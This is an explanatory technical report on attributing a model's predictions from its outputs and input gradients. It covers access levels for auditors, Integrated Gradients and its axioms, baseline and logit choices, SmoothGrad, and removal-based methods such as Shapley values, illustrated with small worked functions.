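# Explaining a Model from Its Outputs and Input Gradients: Methods, Assumptions and Limits

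## What can be seen through outputs and input gradients?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, an image or text, into an output through a computation that is usually too large for a person to follow. One large group of explanation methods works without examining that computation. The explainer (a person or a program) runs the model on chosen inputs, records the outputs and sometimes how strongly they respond to each part of the input, and builds an explanation from these records. Such explanations can have legal weight. Casper, Kolt and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that people in the European Union who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may in turn entitle them to a remedy.

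### Reading a linear function

The model is a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns a number f(x). A feature is whatever unit the explainer wants to reason about, such as a table column, a pixel, a word or a sentence. If a model has several outputs, f is one of them. For example, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of one class, which is the raw score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. A query is one evaluation of f at an input the explainer chooses.

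Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 3x1 − 2x2 + 1, where x1 is income and x2 is existing debt, both in some standard unit, and approves everyone who scores above zero. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 2 and gets the loan. An explainer who sees scores and knows that f is linear can recover f with three queries. The value f(0, 0) = 1 is the constant. Subtracting it from f(1, 0) = 4 and f(0, 1) = −1 gives the weights, 3 and −2.

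If the lender's system instead returns a probability p, using the usual logistic conversion, the applicant's logit of 2 becomes 0.881. This loses little information, because ln(p / (1 − p)) recovers the logit. Rounding to two decimals loses more, because the interface then returns 1.00 for every logit above about 5.3, which hides any differences among them.

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of f, one per feature. Each measures how fast the output changes as that feature alone increases. For the lender's rule, the gradient is (3, −2) at every point, so one query that returns both the score and the gradient can replace three that return only the score.

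If the explainer sees only the label, "approve" or "decline", it has to search for the decision boundary. From (1, 1), the decision flips when income falls to 1/3 or when debt rises to 2. Repeatedly halving the search interval locates both points accurately in at most a few dozen queries. The distances, 2/3 and 1, show that income weighs one and a half times as much as debt and in the opposite direction, but not whether the weights are 3 and −2 or 30 and −20, because multiplying the whole rule by ten changes no decision.

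Text outputs are harder still to work with, because they are not numbers. The explainer can estimate the probability of an answer by giving a language model the same prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears, but estimating a single probability near one half to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 samples. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, show that calls also multiply for a classifier that runs a label-only base model on many random subsets of an input's words and takes a majority vote. Explaining the vote with an ordinary method can require more than 1,000 altered inputs and more than 1,000 subsets of each, so one explanation may take a million calls. Wang and Jia avoid this by reusing the votes that the classifier has already collected.

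Everything recovered above depended on knowing that f is linear. For an arbitrary function, three scores give only its values at the inputs queried, and a gradient describes it only near one point. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can support a guarantee about a black-box system.

### Levels of access

Auditors describe levels of access to a model with terms from software testing. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations (the intermediate numbers inside a neural network). White-box access is full access, including access to the weights and the freedom to retrain the model. They also define "de facto" white-box access, which lets an outsider run any computation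 on the model through an interface but not copy its parameters. Four levels are enough for explanation methods.

| What the explainer gets | Usual name in auditing | What it yields for the lender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label or text only | Black-box | The boundary, after a search; never the scale |
| Scores | Grey-box, for language models | Everything, after three queries |
| Scores and input gradients | White-box or de facto white-box | Everything, after one query |
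| Full internals | White-box | Everything, with no query |

The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" can mislead, because explainability researchers draw the line between them differently. Wang and Jia call LIME and Shapley values, two approaches that work from altered inputs, black-box methods, and note that many works feed the model's output probabilities into them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities and logits as grey-box. Both usages make sense in context. A credit model is built to produce a score, so the score is its output, whereas a language model is built to produce text, and the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) is an intermediate quantity that the provider can share or withhold. It is therefore safer to name the quantity being read, such as log-probabilities,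 than to rely on either term.

Only methods that need nothing but outputs are strictly "model-agnostic", meaning that they work on any model, although people often use the term for this whole family of methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, explains that a black-box audit is agnostic about a model's inner workings because it never examines them. A gradient method also requires the function to have a useful gradient, which an ensemble of decision trees does not, because its output stays flat and then jumps. Someone with access to the model's internals must also compute the gradient and provide it. Because there is no derivative with respect to a word, gradient methods for text differentiate with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

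Input gradients belong with outputs more than with internals. Two networks that return the same output for every input also have the same input gradients wherever these exist, even though the networks may be built differently and their activations may have nothing in common. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance as an axiom, which says that functionally equivalent models should receive identical attributions. An explanation made from outputs and input gradients alone satisfies this axiom, as long as the explainer makes the same choices for both models. Wang and Jia class Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up input gradients along a line, as white-box because they say such methods require the architecture, parameters and gradients, but the method itself uses only the gradients.

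### Who has which access in 2026

A model's developer can take any reading from it, and so can anyone who downloads a model with open weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through a controlled interface. Outsiders cannot access a closed model's gradients or attention weights, according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026). The method in that paper uses only text. It trains a separate model on prompts and responses, then uses that model to score the sentences of a prompt.

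Outside evaluators have had only somewhat more access than customers. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that the voluntary audits then publicly known involved black-box access plus limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still described evaluators as often restricted to queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), called grey-box and white-box access "currently highly limited". According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate, as adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks that outside evaluators get the same access as in-house ones, but its list of minimum requirements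 includes intermediate activations and fine-tuning and omits gradients.

The terms of evaluators' access began to change in the autumn of 2026. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, records that the heads of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's head had promised.

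Each assessor's terms determine whether it can compute input gradients. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of resources: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation. An assessor can compute gradients if it may run its own code on a checkpoint, but not if it may only sample from it. The part of the agreement that covers METR uses the word "sampling". Goodfire's researchers are to analyse model internals, so they are the most likely to have access to gradients.

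Developers have a reason to limit access to gradients, which can reveal a model's weights. A single gradient of the lender's rule, for example, reveals both of its weights. Large networks are harder to recover, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to gradients and activations makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and that even log-probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. De facto white-box access reduces the risk because the developer's own servers compute the gradient and the weights never leave them, but it does not remove the risk entirely.

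### Four choices behind every explanation

For a given level of access, an explainer must choose which inputs to query, what to read at each one, what to compare the readings with, and how to summarise them. Methods with very different names often differ in only one or two of these choices.

A method may query the model on the explained input alone, its close neighbours, points along a line, hybrids that take some features from one input and the rest from another, or a whole dataset. Hybrids are convenient but can be unrealistic, for example by combining an income and a debt that no real applicant has together.

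Reading the model's output in logits or in probabilities can change the explanation. Raising the applicant's income from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the logit, whatever the debt. It adds 0.25 to the probability for someone without debt (from 0.73 to 0.98) and 0.61 for someone with a debt of 1 (from 0.27 to 0.88). So income and debt act separately on the logit but jointly on the probability, though the lender's decisions are the same.

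The comparison is usually with a baseline, a reference input or a distribution of inputs that stands for "nothing in particular". Sarpong and Commey list common candidates: all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Against the baseline (0, 0), the applicant's income contributed +3 to the score and the debt −2. Against a richer applicant at (2, 1), income contributed −3 and debt nothing. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of having an income at all, and the second measures the effect of having less of it than somebody else. A plain gradient needs no baseline, because it compares the input with inputs very close to it.

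The last step is to summarize the readings, which the explainer may do by averaging them, fitting a simple formula to them, or looking for the smallest input change that alters the output. For a linear function with a fixed baseline, the reasonable ways of averaging and fitting agree, which is one reason linear examples make these methods look better than they are.

Sarpong and Commey divide the same subject into five specifications: a value function (what it means for a feature to be absent), a reference, a path, a perturbation distribution and a conservation rule. The path and the perturbation distribution both determine where to query the model. The reference is the baseline. The value function combines the first and third choices, since it determines what replaces an absent feature. The conservation rule governs how a method passes a quantity backwards through a network's layers, which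 requires access to the network's internals.

### What comes out, and when it is right

These methods most often produce an attribution, which is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to show how much each feature counted in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey treat this as one narrow kind of explanation among several. Another kind is a rule. In the lender's case, "every applicant with an income of at least 1/2 and a debt of at most 1 gets the loan" is true and contains no feature scores. A third kind describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision. An applicant at (0, 1) scores −1 and is refused, but would have got the loan with an income above 1/3. A fourth kind summarizes the model over a population, for instance by describing how the average score moves as income rises across all applicants.

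Many attributions satisfy completeness, which means that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or minus the mean output if the baseline is a distribution. Here the output difference between (1, 1) and (0, 0) is 2 − 1 = 1, and the scores sum to 3 − 2 = 1. Completeness is easy to check, but it does not guarantee that an attribution is meaningful, since the nonsensical attribution (10, −9) also sums to 1.

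The attribution (10, −9) lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Casper and colleagues cite a report in which the US standards institute NIST calls this explanation accuracy and asks that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A loan officer may accept the explanation that income decided a case because it seems natural, even if the model ignored income. Faithfulness is much harder to check than completeness, because for most models nobody has a list of true scores to compare the attribution with.

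A reader can see everything that a very small function does. This report uses two such functions as test cases from here on, both at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The product example is f = x1 · x2², in which neither feature has any effect while the other is zero. The saturating example is f = min(1, x1 + x2), in which either feature alone brings the output to its maximum. Both functions equal 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a complete attribution must divide a total of 1 between the two features. An explainer who queried only those two points could not tell the functions apart. A third query at (1, 0) would distinguish them, because the product example returns 0 there and the saturating example returns 1.

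## What do input gradients say about one prediction?

An input gradient gives a linear approximation of the model around one input. If an explainer changes the features of x by small amounts δ1, …, δd, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ1 · ∂f/∂x1 + … + δd · ∂f/∂xd,

where the partial derivatives are those at x. How far from x this holds depends on the model. Where the gradient changes smoothly, the error grows with the square of the distance. Many networks instead consist of ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), and such a network is linear in patches. There the approximation is exact until the change crosses into another patch, after which it can be badly wrong.

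At (1, 1), the product example x1 · x2² has the gradient (x2², 2 · x1 · x2) = (1, 2), so a small change in x2 moves the output twice as far as the same change in x1. The linear approximation at this point gives 1.3 for (1.1, 1.1), close to the true output of 1.331, but it gives −2 for the baseline (0, 0), where the true output is 0.

The saturating example min(1, x1 + x2) has the gradient (0, 0) at the same input. This is exact as a local description, because changing either feature has no effect unless their sum falls below 1. The prediction still depends on the features, since the output without them is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a version with a single feature, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation, so at x = 2 the gradient is 0 although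 the feature produced the whole output.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) points out that computing all the partial derivatives takes only one forward and one backward pass through a network. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. Changing one feature at a time would take 50,177 queries for an image of 224 × 224 grey pixels, and would only estimate the gradient.

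Plain gradients can expose what a classifier relies on, despite their narrowness. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, and the gradients showed that the square had led it to classify a 7 as a 3. In another experiment, they joined flower measurements to unrelated tumour measurements. Removing the flower features at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network was using them. The gradients identified these features, whereas LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs on altered inputs, found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. However, these networks had only two hidden layers, and gradients behave worse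 in deep networks.

### From sensitivity to contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, but many users want to know how much each feature contributed to the output. The lender's rule 3x1 − 2x2 + 1 has the gradient (3, −2) for every applicant, so the gradient gives an applicant with no debt the same explanation as one with heavy debt. Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. An applicant with an income of 2 and no debt then gets (6, 0), and the applicant at (1, 1) gets (3, −2). With a nonzero baseline x′, the method multiplies each derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead. For a linear function, these products are the exact contributions.

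For other functions, they need not add up to the change in output. The product example gets (1, 2), which sums to 3, although the output rose by only 1. The saturating example gets (0, 0). Taking the gradient at the baseline does not help, because the product example then gets (0, 0) and the saturating example gets (1, 1), which sums to 2. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe a variant that expands the model around a nearby point where its output is zero. They warn that for a deep network it may be impossible to find a point whose linear expansion gives the prediction.

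Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the gradients between the two ends as well. The explainer draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each partial derivative along the line, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In both examples the line consists of the points (t, t), with t running from 0 to 1.

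| t | Product: output | Product: gradient | Saturating: output | Saturating: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | (0.04, 0.08) | 0.4 | (1, 1) |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | (0.16, 0.32) | 0.8 | (1, 1) |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | (0.36, 0.72) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | (0.64, 1.28) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 0) |

For the product example, the gradient on the line is (t², 2t²), and its average is (1/3, 2/3). For the saturating example, the gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the line and (0, 0) on the second, so its average is (1/2, 1/2). Every feature rises by 1, so these averages are the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that for a product of powers of features, each measured from the baseline, IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents,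 which explains the 1 : 2 split in the product example.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the model's output a fraction t of the way along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives IG1 + … + IGd, which must therefore equal f(x) − f(x′).

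IG still works if the model's output has a few kinks along the line, as the saturating example shows, but it fails if the output jumps. A decision tree's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so IG would assign zero to every feature even if the output changed between the two ends of the line.

IG can be undefined when a kink runs along the whole line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the line. Software still returns an answer, but the answer depends on how the function is written. If the software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, it returns (0, 1) for x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and (1, 0) for x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), although both expressions equal max(x1, x2). Near the kink, IG is defined but unstable. It gives all the credit to x1 at (1, 0.99) and to x2 at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 both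 times. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the rate at which IG changes with the input may have no bound for a ReLU network, but is bounded if the model's gradient changes at a bounded rate.

In practice the explainer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

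With m = 10, the scores in the product example are 0.385 and 0.770, which sum to 1.155 instead of exactly 1. With m = 100, the sum is 1.015. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval instead of the end gives a sum of 0.9975 with m = 10. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs and adding steps if the two are not close.

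The same paper contains evidence that the scores can be useful. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so the network really did treat those atoms alike.

### Axioms and the choice of path

Much of IG's appeal rests on axioms. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues ask for four properties:

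- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this in the one-feature saturation example.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attribution is the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal to each other in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

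Adding up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line, satisfies most of the properties on this list. On the product example, raising x1 first and then x2 yields (0, 1), because x1 has no effect while x2 is zero. The opposite order yields (1, 0). Both paths satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy these four axioms, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Both claims turned out to need further conditions.

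Sundararajan and colleagues based the path claim on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among its users, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over. Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back. For example, a path can run once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). On the product example, this path gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2. The four axioms hold, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output.

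Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average attributions over paths along which no feature reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under some conditions. The four axioms allow a large family of methods, including IG and Shapley values.

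Symmetry does not reduce that family to the straight line either. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that the axiom restricts a path only where two features have equal values, so the path may bend wherever they differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, in the input, the baseline and the model alike. With both axioms, IG is the only method left among those that follow a single path without doubling back. They also give sets of axioms that single out IG among all attribution methods that use a baseline. One set includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

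Proportionality makes sense for dividing a return among investors who put in the same kind of money, but less obviously for dividing a prediction between age and blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Their theorems show which assumptions lead to IG, but give no reason to use it to someone who rejects one of those assumptions. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), the axioms determine the attribution formula once a user, or a generative model trained on data, has chosen a smooth path.

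### The baseline is part of the question

The product example shows how much IG depends on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), IG divides the credit into 1/3 and 2/3. With (0, 1), only x1 changes, so it gets all the credit, and with (1, 0), x2 gets all of it for the same reason. A user who chooses (0, 1) is asking what x1 added given that x2 was already there.

With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in an image, so IG gives black pixels no credit whatever the network computes. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. Gradient times input has the same defect when zero encodes black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that it can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The arithmetic is right, because black pixels add nothing to a black image. But a user who asks why the network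 recognised the blackbird wants a comparison with an image in which something else takes the bird's place. A white baseline lets the bird's black pixels receive credit, but white pixels then receive none. Some explainers average the results for a black and a white baseline, and others average over many random baselines.

The same baseline values can also represent different inputs, depending on the encoding. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that do the same computation on handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros gave different attributions for the two networks, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Plain gradients were the same for both networks, as were IG attributions when the baseline was a black image in each encoding.

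Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because if someone imperceptibly altered a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero and used it as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual word. They justify this by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

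Models that predict a quantity also need a reference value. A classifier's decision boundary provides a natural zero, but a predicted house price has no equivalent, so Letzgus and colleagues require the user to specify the reference. Comparing the prediction with the local average explains why this house's predicted price differs from that average, whereas comparing it with zero mostly explains why houses cost anything.

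### Gradients of logits and of probabilities

For the lender, the logit and the probability carry the same information, but this is not true of a classifier that computes a separate logit for each class. Such a classifier turns its logits z1, …, zC into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zC)). Adding the same quantity g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities and their gradients stay the same for every input. However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

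Suppose the lender's rule gives "approve" the logit 3x1 − 2x2 + 1 and "decline" the logit 0. Adding 10x2 − 3x1 to both leaves every applicant's probability unchanged. But the "approve" logit becomes 8x2 + 1, with gradient (0, 8), so income appears irrelevant and debt appears to help. Gradient times input and IG change too, because both use the logit's derivatives. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two networks have the same probabilities but different "approve" logits.

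*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce such a pair of networks by accident. Using the difference between two logits avoids the ambiguity, because that difference equals ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) and does not depend on g. In the lender's case, its gradient is (3, −2) both before and after the change. Explaining the difference also answers the more specific question of why the model favours one class over another.

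Gradients of probabilities are also free of the ambiguity, but they saturate, shrinking toward zero as the model becomes more certain. The gradient of the approval probability is p(1 − p) · (3, −2). For the applicant at (1, 1) it is about (0.31, −0.21). For someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, it is about (0.00005, −0.00003), because the model is already almost certain. Ross and colleagues explain more generally that a gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary and useful for locating it, but can be too small to be informative far away. In the lender's case, the ratio between the features stays the same, but the gradient's scale is useless for comparing applicants.

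Logit gradients of trained networks often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits double as a rough model of the data. If exp(zᵢ(x)), suitably scaled, represents how common the input x is among members of class i, the logit gradient points towards inputs more typical of that class. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks so that this implicit data model fitted the real images better or worse. Improving the fit made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, while worsening it made them less so. If they are right, the gradient of the "cat" logit may highlight whatever makes a picture look like a typical cat, including fur that would count equally for "dog".

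However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the performance of gradient methods varies significantly with the choice between logits and probabilities, and that logits gave better localisation for both plain gradients and integration methods. This is compatible with the logit-shift result, because ordinary training may happen to produce a harmless g even though the probabilities don't guarantee it. An explanation should therefore state which output it differentiates.

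### Gradients that change too fast

Two functions can have almost the same outputs and very different gradients. For example, the single-feature function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so the gradient at any one point is close to arbitrary.

Deep networks can behave similarly. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image, by so little in total that a person could not tell the first version from the last. The network classified the image correctly throughout, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. Samek and colleagues ran the image network VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself.

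Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, explain why the gradients for different inputs become less alike as a network gets deeper. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the routes through its layers on which every unit is active. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of active routes that the two inputs have in common, and the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L over L layers. With 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million, and the gradients look like white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L when the network also uses batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values. The proofs cover fully connected networks with random initial weights. Balduzzi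 and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, though the barbell video shows that it can persist after training.

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n,

where ∇f is the gradient and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They found by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. For the wavy function above, noise with σ = 0.01 brings the exact average to 1, the slope of the underlying line. A sample of 50 does less well. It shrinks the random part only by a factor of about seven, which leaves a typical error of 1, as large as the slope itself.

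The exact average is also the gradient of a blurred model, which returns the mean output over noisy copies of its input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. That is hard to reconcile with the formula unless it means that the original model stays as jagged as before, which is true. SmoothGrad describes the model's average behaviour across a neighbourhood. Somebody who wants to know how a tiny, deliberate change could alter this particular output needs the unsmoothed gradient, because the local fluctuations affect the answer.

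A smoother map may not be a more faithful one. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those of plain gradients or IG, but they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be central to the network's decision. Display choices also affect how clear a map looks. For photographs, they preferred to show absolute values, because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones. Absolute values make the object easier to see but hide whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

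Smoothing also does not fix saturation. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives about (0.0002, 0.0002) for the saturating example, because almost none of the noisy copies leave the flat region. For the product example it gives (1.04, 2), barely different from the plain gradient. IG's path leaves the flat region, but fast-changing gradients make its sum unreliable. On the wavy function between 0 and 1, the exact integral is 1.01 and the 20-step sum is −0.66. The completeness check would reveal this error. Smilkov and colleagues therefore combine the two methods by averaging IG over noisy copies of the input. This makes the maps more coherent, but the scores now sum to the mean output over those copies minus the output at the baseline. That sum can differ from the total for the input itself.

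## What do predictions on altered inputs say?

An explainer can also find out what a feature contributes without any gradient, by switching the feature off and reading the output again. Models rarely have an off switch for their inputs, so the explainer imitates one by giving the feature its baseline value. If D is the set of all features and S is the set that stays on, the value function is

v(S) = f(x, with every feature outside S set to its baseline value).

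So v(D) is the output at the input, and v(∅), with nothing on, is the output at the baseline. With two features there are four combinations:

| Features on | Product example | Saturating example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) collected 26 methods that work by removing features. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The choices are independent, so the researchers could recombine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

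The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace it with a fixed baseline value, as in the value function above. Other methods average the model's output over values of the feature drawn from a dataset. A marginal value function draws these values regardless of the remaining features, while a conditional one draws them from their distribution given the remaining features.

The output measured is usually the prediction, but it can also be the model's error. Suppose the lender's applicant at (1, 1) got the loan and then defaulted. Her income had raised the approval probability from 0.27 to 0.88. This made the prediction worse, raising the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error, from 0.31 to 2.13. The methods below measure the prediction and differ mainly in how they summarise its changes.

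### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out scores a feature by how far the output drops when that feature alone returns to its baseline value:

aᵢ = v(D) − v(D without i).

Researchers call this method occlusion when the features are image patches. It takes only d + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each of the d features.

The product example gets (1, 1), because removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. The scores sum to 2 although the output rose by only 1, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness. The saturating example gets (0, 0), because the remaining feature keeps the output at 1.

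Text can contain such redundancy. If a contract names the governing law in two sentences, a language model may give the same answer when either one is deleted, so both score zero. Deleting both would reveal their importance, but that requires finding the right pair, and a document of 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs.

The reverse procedure starts from the baseline and switches on a single feature, which gives v({i}) − v(∅). The results are (0, 0) for the product example and (1, 1) for the saturating one, the reverse of the earlier results. Each procedure tests a feature in only one context, with the other features all on or all off.

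### Averaging over many contexts

A mask is a list of d ones and zeros that records which features are on. Random masks can be used to test a feature with different combinations of the other features on. RISE, a method for images, draws many masks in which each feature is on with probability 1/2. It scores a feature by the average output over the masks in which that feature is on. The scores are (1/2, 1/2) for the product example and (1, 1) for the saturating example.

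RISE can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. If the product example had a third, ignored feature, that feature would score 1/4, the average output over all masks. Subtracting the average output over the masks that leave a feature out from that feature's RISE score gives the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. The Banzhaf value is (1/2, 1/2) for both examples and zero for an ignored feature, but it does not always satisfy completeness. For the function x1 · x2 · x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of 1.

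The Shapley value restores completeness by weighting the contexts differently. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a model, it starts with every feature off and switches them on one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output at the moment it comes on, over all d! orders:

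φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features have two possible orders. In the product example, whichever feature comes second gets all the credit. The two orders give (0, 1) and (1, 0), as do the two paths along the edges of the square, and the averages are (1/2, 1/2). In the saturating example, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and the averages are again (1/2, 1/2).

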